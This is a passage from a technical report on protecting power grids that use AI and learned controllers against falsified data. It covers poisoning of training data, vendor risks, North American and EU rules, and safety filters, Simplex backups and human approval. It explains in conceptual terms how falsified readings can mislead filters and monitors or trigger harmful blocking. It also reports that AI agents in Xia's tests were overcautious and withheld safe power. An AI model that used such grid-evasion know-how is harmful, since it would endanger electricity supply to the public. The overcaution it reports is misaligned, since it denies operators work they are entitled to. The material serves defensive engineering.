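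Much of their advice concerns datasets gathered from the public web, where an attacker can buy enough expired domains to poison a dataset for about $1,000, and in one case $60. Grid archives aren't gathered from the web, but language-model assistants do learn from web text. A utility that buys one can't inspect the training data and can only ask the developer to certify that it contained no known compromised material.

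### Vendors and cloud hosts

When a vendor trains or runs the model, the operator's logins and logs no longer cover the data's whole path. CISA and its partners advise utilities to know where their training data is stored and to keep control of it, including when a vendor accesses it from abroad. Contracts should require suppliers to disclose which products contain AI, where the models run and what they do with operating data. Suppliers should also tell the operator when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. The operator should be able to switch off the AI features, and should ask whether the product can run without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud.

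The agencies single out network diagrams and other engineering records as data with lasting value to an attacker. These records contain much of what an attacker needs to work out the matrix $H$ used in state estimation and build false readings that pass the residual test. Measurements also deserve care, because a model trained on them can retain traces of the readings even if the vendor deletes them afterward.

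A contract is useful for settling who has to act and who pays, but it doesn't stop an intruder who takes over the vendor's platform. Batteries controlled through a cloud service will accept the intruder's commands because they come from the real service. CISA's zero trust guide recommends granting vendors access only for a named task and a limited time. That works for a technician who updates firmware twice a year, but not for a company that dispatches batteries every few seconds. For that company, the only limit left is on how much the device will do in response to a command.

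### Mandatory standards in North America

All of this guidance is voluntary, but NERC's standards are mandatory for the companies it registers. In the United States, they take effect once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

NERC's *CIP-012-2* covers real-time data passing between control centres. It took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional enforcers. Companies must write and carry out a plan to protect the data from disclosure, unauthorised modification and loss. The earlier version covered only disclosure and modification, according to Texas RE's *CIP-012 Remote Connectivity*, and the new one adds availability and the recovery of broken links. Companies choose their own methods, such as encryption or restricting physical access to unencrypted stretches of the network.

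CIP-012 does not cover links from substations to control centres, or control centres that send out data only about the plant or substation on their own site. If the German fault had happened under this rule, the rule would have applied to the copy of the readings that TenneT passed to Amprion, but the frozen 723 MW value would have arrived unchanged. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* (2026), by a compliance consultant, reports that NERC has dropped CIP-012 from its monitoring priorities for 2027. The standard still applies, but auditors will probably spend less time on it.

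CIP-015 requires companies to monitor traffic inside their protected networks, but nobody has to comply yet. According to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026), control centres must start on 1 October 2028 under the first version. The second version, approved on 10 August 2026, extends the duty in stages until October 2031. It adds the systems that control electronic and physical access, which FERC (2025) had told NERC to include. Dragos found adequate monitoring in only 46% of the industrial sites it assessed. Dragos sells monitoring, and its clients may not be typical, but the long timetable suggests that regulators also expect a lot of work.

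Both versions apply to systems that NERC rates high-impact, and to medium-impact ones that outsiders can reach over a routable network. Low-impact sites are exempt but have lighter duties, which now include documented controls on vendors' remote access. In March 2026, FERC approved a stronger standard for these sites, CIP-003-11, to guard against a coordinated attack on many small sites (FERC, 2026). After a transition period, their owners will have to authenticate remote users, protect passwords in transit and detect malicious communications.

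A control centre that runs generation is rated medium-impact if it controls at least 1,500 MW in one interconnection, so the three 600 MW battery platforms in the British example would all rate low. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026) reports that FERC's auditors found affiliates and vendors holding aggregated control of generation, shared control centres rated low, and new generation running before its owners had registered it.

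### European law

The EU's network code on electricity cybersecurity covers cross-border electricity flows. National authorities use an impact index to identify high-impact and critical-impact companies. Unlike CIP-012, which sets one rule for one kind of data link, the code requires these companies to meet common minimum controls, or stricter ones for critical processes, and to pass some requirements on to suppliers. The regulation has been in force since June 2024, but its duties phase in over several years because grid operators first have to agree on the risk assessments and the controls.

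NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, is broader. It covers electricity suppliers, producers and grid operators, as well as companies that offer aggregation, demand response or storage. They must manage the security of their networks and suppliers, control access and report serious incidents. It generally leaves out companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. Member states had to put the directive into national law by October 2024. In May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of them for not having fully done so.

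| Organisation | Under NERC's standards | Under NIS2 and the network code |
|---|---|---|
| Small distribution utility | Mostly outside, since US federal law leaves local distribution to the states | Outside if below the size limit, unless its government designates it |
| Solar, wind or battery site of a few megawatts | Outside | Usually outside if its owner is small |
| Cloud aggregator | Outside unless it registers, for example as a generator operator | Inside NIS2 if medium-sized or larger; inside the network code only if an authority identifies it |
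| Supplier of weather data or forecasts | Outside; customers can set terms by contract | Mostly outside unless it belongs to another listed category |

Europe treats the aggregator as a company with its own security duties, whereas in North America those duties generally fall on the organizations NERC has registered.

### Rules on training data

CIP-012 protects readings while they move between control centres for real-time use. It doesn't cover the same readings a year later in a file on an analyst's computer. CIP-015 would help staff notice an intruder in a protected network but doesn't require anyone to check archived readings. The network code and NIS2 protect the systems that hold the data, but they also set no specific duties for training sets.

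The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow set practices for training, validation and test data, and to take appropriate measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The Act's preamble describes such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. Learned software that sheds load to prevent a collapse could qualify. A demand forecast or a battery trading program probably would not, even though a corrupted one can move a great deal of power. The preamble also excludes tools used only for cybersecurity, which would seem to include many detectors of false data.

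The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses on this list, and in spring 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed that date. The delay matters less for software already in service, because the Act generally covers systems in use before the start date only if their design later changes significantly.

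## Limiting what a misled controller can do

Signing, zoning and clean archives reduce the chance that false data reaches a controller, but some may still get through. Engineers can limit the damage by restricting which actions the controller can carry out. These restrictions have different weaknesses, but most fail when they rely on the same data that misled the controller.

### Fixed limits on each action

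The simplest restriction limits how much and how fast a device may change its power. Suppose one platform controls 1,500 MW of batteries, and a false price makes it switch them all from full discharge to full charge. Without a limit, the grid loses 3,000 MW in about a second. If each battery may change by only 10% of its rating per second, the same swing takes 20 seconds, which gives governors time to respond. If a remote command may also change a battery's output by no more than half its rating in any ten minutes, the swing stops at 750 MW, well below the 1,800 MW loss that Britain's grid is secured against.

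These caps use no live data, so a false measurement cannot loosen them. They have to be built into the device, where a remote update cannot change them, because intruders in Ukraine and Poland replaced the firmware of field equipment.

However, batteries that sell fast frequency response may have to switch between charging and discharging within a second. An engineer can allow that speed only in response to the battery's own frequency measurement, and apply the slow limit to every command that arrives over a network.

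### A power-flow check before release

A fixed cap does not account for the state of the grid, and a 20 MW change that is harmless at noon may overload a line at 6 p.m. A second restriction is to calculate the power flows an action would cause and block the action if any of them would exceed a limit.

Rafy built such a check for commands from language-model assistants and tested it on a simulated 14-bus grid. It blocks any command that would split the network, overload a line or generator, or disconnect too many customers. Each calculation typically took under a millisecond. In the 500 simulated attacks, the check released none of the unsafe actions that the stand-in for the language model proposed. But Rafy used the same grid model to decide which actions were unsafe, so this result shows only that the check follows its own rules.

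Rafy's second experiment is more informative because it gave the check slightly wrong information. When the true demand at each bus differed from the reported demand by up to 20%, the check accepted 5.6% of unsafe actions. When the true line ratings were all 20% lower than in the model, it accepted 30%. Random demand errors partly cancel out, but overstated line ratings all make the check more likely to approve an action, and an attacker would choose errors that do the same.

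Blocking an action also doesn't fix a problem the grid already has. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, added a one-step check to a learned line-switching agent in the Grid2Op simulator. After a forced line outage, the agent survived 158 steps on average with the check and 50 without it. Even with the check, the most heavily loaded line peaked at 114% of its limit on average. On a larger grid, the agent survived every run without the check, and adding it raised the average peak loading from 88% to 91%. The paper is a weak source, since it contains a placeholder for its figures and describes what replaces a blocked action in two different ways. According to its appendix, the replacement is to do nothing, which would explain the 114% peak, because doing nothing cannot relieve a line that an outage has overloaded.

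### The nearest permitted action

A safety filter replaces a forbidden action with the closest one the limits permit. For one battery and one line, it solves

$$\min_{u}\ (u - u_{\text{prop}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad F + u \le F_{\max}, \quad 0 \le u \le u_{\max}$$

where $u_{\text{prop}}$ is the discharge the controller proposes, $u$ the discharge the filter sends to the battery, $F$ the present flow on the line and $F_{\max}$ its limit. All the battery's power is assumed to flow over this line.

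Suppose the line carries 150 MW, its limit is 200 MW, and a learned controller's command is to discharge 80 MW. The line can take only 50 MW more, so the filter lowers the command to 50 MW, the closest permitted value. With several batteries, the optimisation also divides the cut among them. If the commands for two batteries on the same line are 60 and 20 MW, the smallest total change (in squared distance) takes 15 MW from each, leaving 45 and 5 MW.

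The filter does not need to know how the controller works. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) notes that grid operators may be unable to verify every new controller for thousands of small devices, and that manufacturers may not want to disclose their algorithms. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) proposes, but does not test, placing a filter over load-frequency control too, so that its commands cannot overload lines.

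Now suppose an attacker has falsified the flow reading, and the line really carries 190 MW. The filter still receives a reading of 150 MW and cuts the request to 50 MW, so the line ends up at 240 MW, 20% over its limit, while the log records a successful intervention. If the attacker lowers the reading to 120 MW, the filter passes the whole 80 MW request and the line carries 270 MW, the same as it would without the filter.

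The filter therefore needs an independent reading, such as one from a meter at the far end of the line with its own communication channel. If that meter reads 190 MW and the main one 150, the filter cannot determine which is right, but it can choose an action that is safe under both readings, in this case 10 MW. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) addresses the general problem, in which an attacker controls so many sensors that the readings fit more than one state. In the drone tests of *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), the filter kept the aircraft out of forbidden areas while one of its two sensor units was under attack. A grid has far more sensors than a drone, but often has fewer independent ones for any particular line.

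### A test with independent meters

To measure the benefit of independence, Xia also tested a check that starts from customers' meters instead of the shared data. For requests to export more solar power, it reads the voltage at the four points where the request would raise it most, adds the predicted rise and compares the result with the limit. If a meter reads 4.2% above nominal and the request would add 1.2%, the total of 5.4% would exceed the 5% limit, whatever the state estimate shows. The check then applies a quarter or half of the request as a trial and compares the actual change in voltage with the predicted one.

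| Check | Unsafe requests approved under false data | Safe requests rejected with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Power flow from the shared data | 95% | 3% |
| Same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Fresh readings from the falsified source | 94% | 3% |
| Independent meters, only compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Independent meters plus predicted rise and trial step | 3% | 22% |

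Wider margins are a poor substitute for independent data, because the attacker can target values just inside them. How the software uses the independent readings also matters. When Xia fed the same four readings into state estimation and set both methods to reject safe requests about equally often, the estimator approved 32% of unsafe requests, while the direct check approved 8%. The estimator blends the true readings with many false ones, and in this test the true readings corrected only about a sixth of the error.

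The check rejected 22% of safe requests, probably more than it would in ordinary operation, because Xia placed every request close to the voltage limit. Most of the rejections were for requests within a quarter of a percent of that limit. More meters make the check both safer and stricter. With sixteen, it approved 0.2% of unsafe requests but rejected 37% of safe ones.

An attack designed specifically against the check got 20% of unsafe requests through. The check also approved 12% of unsafe requests when the utility's records put a solar installation on the wrong phase, partly because the meters carry the same wrong labels. A utility whose meters stop reporting, as Nova Scotia's did, would lose the check altogether.

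Xia also tested whether the check has to be mandatory. AI agents that had the check available as a tool used it in 93% to 100% of runs. Making it mandatory for them did not reduce violations, because almost all the remaining ones came from errors in the check itself. A simple program that never used the check caused 72 violations, and making the check mandatory prevented all of them. An operator cannot know in advance whether a proposer will use the check voluntarily, so the requirement protects against one that would not.

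### A filter inside the inverter

Another way to avoid falsified remote data is to use none. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, designed a filter that runs in each inverter and reads only the frequency there and how fast it is changing. It adjusts the inverter's power to satisfy a condition of the form

$$\frac{d\omega}{dt} \ge -a\,(\omega - \omega_{\min})$$

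where $\omega$ is the frequency's deviation from nominal, $\omega_{\min}$ the lowest deviation allowed and $a$ a constant. The closer the frequency gets to the limit, the more slowly it may fall. With a limit of −0.07 Hz and an illustrative $a$ of 2 per second, it may fall at 0.08 Hz per second when the deviation is −0.03, at 0.02 when it is −0.06, and not at all at −0.07.

In simulations of a 39-bus grid with sudden demand increases totalling 525 MW, frequency at several inverters dropped below the limit without the filters. With the filters, it stayed within the limit, whether the grid had five inverter sites or seven. In another run, the inverters at two sites reached their maximum power, and the frequency at one of them broke the limit. The filters cannot make equipment deliver more power than it has. They also have to act quickly, because violations appeared once their response time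 exceeded roughly 12 milliseconds, which is far shorter than the interval of a cloud platform that reads frequency once a second.

Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese did not test the filter against false data. The filter's inputs never cross a network, so an intruder would have to reach the inverter's measuring electronics to falsify them, as the simulated attack on stability prediction did.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

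Filters correct single actions, while a design known as Simplex uses a monitor to switch control entirely from the learned controller to a simple one that engineers have proved safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup only has to keep the system safe, not match the learned controller's performance.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to a neural network that regulates a solar inverter's voltage in a simulated microgrid, a small network that can run on its own. The backup is a droop controller, a standard rule that adjusts output in proportion to the deviation. The paper derives a function that is positive only in states from which the droop controller can keep the voltage within 3% of its target. Every 3.2 milliseconds,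 the monitor predicts the function's value one step ahead, subtracts the largest possible prediction error, and switches to the backup if the result is not positive.

When the researchers used a deliberately bad controller, the monitor switched to the backup about three steps before the voltage would have broken the limit, so the controller stayed in charge for nearly as long as was safe. The backup is slower than the neural network. In one configuration it took 102 milliseconds to settle the voltage, compared with 68 for the network. The researchers then searched 100,000 starting states for inputs that would make the network fail, and found between five and eight in each of three configurations. All of them caused a violation when the network ran alone, but none did with the backup in place.

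The proof assumes that the monitor knows the true state. An attacker who also falsifies the monitor's readings could prevent the switch to the backup controller, and the experiment did not test this. False data can mislead a simple backup too, since the controller misled by TenneT's frozen readings was a fixed formula. A sensible backup for a grid would use the data that is hardest to falsify. One example is load-frequency control that relies only on a locally measured frequency.

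Engineers also have to decide when the backup should hand control back to the neural network. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the original design the backup stays in control for good. Their version returns control and retrains the network on the situation that triggered the switch. This is useful after an ordinary error, but during an attack it could train the network on false readings, so an operator should probably find out why the switch happened before allowing any retraining. Training can also leave a controller entirely dependent on outside correction. According to *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025), this happens when its forbidden actions are always corrected for it, so it never learns the limits itself.

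### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to ensure that every process that uses AI can return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for that return, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. They should also define a known good state, so that staff can tell when to restore a system from backup. Where AI changes control logic directly, the agencies suggest adding points at which a person has to intervene, triggered by safety thresholds or by readings from alternative sensors. Incident plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI system.

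The guidance gives no numbers for any threshold, which is reasonable because it covers every kind of industrial plant. The harder problem is that an operator who uses falsified readings to check a controller's performance against a threshold may never see that performance fall, as happened at TenneT in 2019. The alternative sensors are therefore the most valuable part of the advice.

The guidance's provisions on bypass do not mention rehearsal. A written procedure may depend on a password nobody remembers or on a server the intruder has wiped, and staff discover this only by trying the procedure. An operator who follows the guidance should add regular drills with the AI system actually switched off.

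### The limits of human approval

Requiring a person to approve each action works only if the person has time to review it. A platform that sends 400 batteries a new command every four seconds issues 360,000 commands an hour. People can approve the day's schedule or the limits within which the software may act, but not each command. The agencies warn that problems with active AI can escalate before operators notice them.

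Slower decisions allow time for review, but a dispatcher whose screen shows the same false 150 MW would approve the 50 MW discharge. In January 2019, TenneT's staff similarly approved faulty inputs that they had checked by hand.

Reviewers are also less effective when attacks are rare. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is harmful, and a dispatcher catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. For every 1,000 recommendations, the dispatcher would reject about 50 sound ones and, usually, the one harmful one. Colleagues would soon see the rejections as a nuisance, and the dispatcher would have good reason to reject fewer. CISA advises operators to compare a system's false alarms with how often real problems occur, and they can make the same comparison for the people who check the system.

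There is little evidence on how well dispatchers would catch a misled controller's bad instructions. The agencies present their warnings about overreliance and lost manual skills as judgement and give no measurements. Incidents show that checks can fail but not how often, and investigators rarely hear about the bad instructions that dispatchers noticed and ignored.

Human approval is a better safeguard when the approver can consult information the software did not use. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other sources, including voltage readings, temperature sensors and their own senses. A screen that showed the far-end meter's 190 MW beside the recommendation would give the dispatcher a reason to reject it. But people would tire of making that comparison for every action, so it is better to have software make it and people investigate any disagreements.

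### When blocking is the harmful choice

An attacker who knows about the filter can also try to trigger it. If the line really carries 150 MW and the false reading is 200 MW, the filter reduces the battery's discharge to zero. On an evening when the area is short of power, losing that discharge may do more harm than a modest overload. A filter that uses the more cautious of two readings is easier to trigger, since the attacker has to falsify only one.

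One remedy is to let the filter exceed a limit at a price. Adding an allowed overload $v$ to the optimisation gives

$$\min_{u,\,v}\ (u - 80)^2 + w\,v^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 150 + u \le 200 + v, \quad v \ge 0$$

With a weight $w$ of 9, the filter permits 53 MW, a 3 MW overload. With a weight of 1, it permits 65 MW. An operator could use the high weight normally and the low one in a declared emergency, because a line takes minutes to overheat while frequency can collapse in seconds. Choosing the weight means choosing which harm to risk, so the engineers responsible for the grid should make that choice. An intruder who can change the weight can switch off the filter.

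The allowance also prevents the filter from failing when the line is already above its limit. The strict version has no solution in that case, so the filter returns no action. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* lists as an open question how to guarantee that filters in inverters have a solution within the limits of the equipment's power and stored energy.

The controller itself can also be too cautious. In Xia's tests, AI agents working without the compulsory check released only 68% to 76% of the solar power that could safely have flowed, mostly because they approved only part of a request. A program that trusted its data released 96% when combined with the check. For routine requests, a less cautious controller with a good check may waste less power than a cautious controller.

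### Manual operation and restoration

When staff can no longer trust the software, they can switch it off and run the equipment by hand, as the Ukrainian companies did in 2015 to restore supply within hours. That worked because crews could drive to the substations and close breakers there. Nobody can operate hundreds of batteries that way, so each battery needs a default mode that it adopts on its own when it loses contact with its remote controller or rejects its commands.

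The default response to an attack also needs careful design. Suppose an operator cuts off 400 batteries of 5 MW from a compromised platform while all are discharging at full power. If they all drop to zero at once, the grid loses 2,000 MW, more than Britain's secured loss, and the defence causes the event it was meant to prevent. Batteries that reduce their output gradually, at different times, and keep responding to locally measured frequency would avoid this.

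Relays and load shedding still act underneath these layers. If they cannot stop a collapse, operators have to rebuild the grid in stages, and to do that they need to know the actual position of each breaker and the voltage at each substation. If the control centre's data is suspect, crews have to read local instruments and report by telephone or radio, which is slow and needs more people than most shifts have. A realistic drill would therefore show false data on the control room's screens and have staff work out the state of the grid without them.
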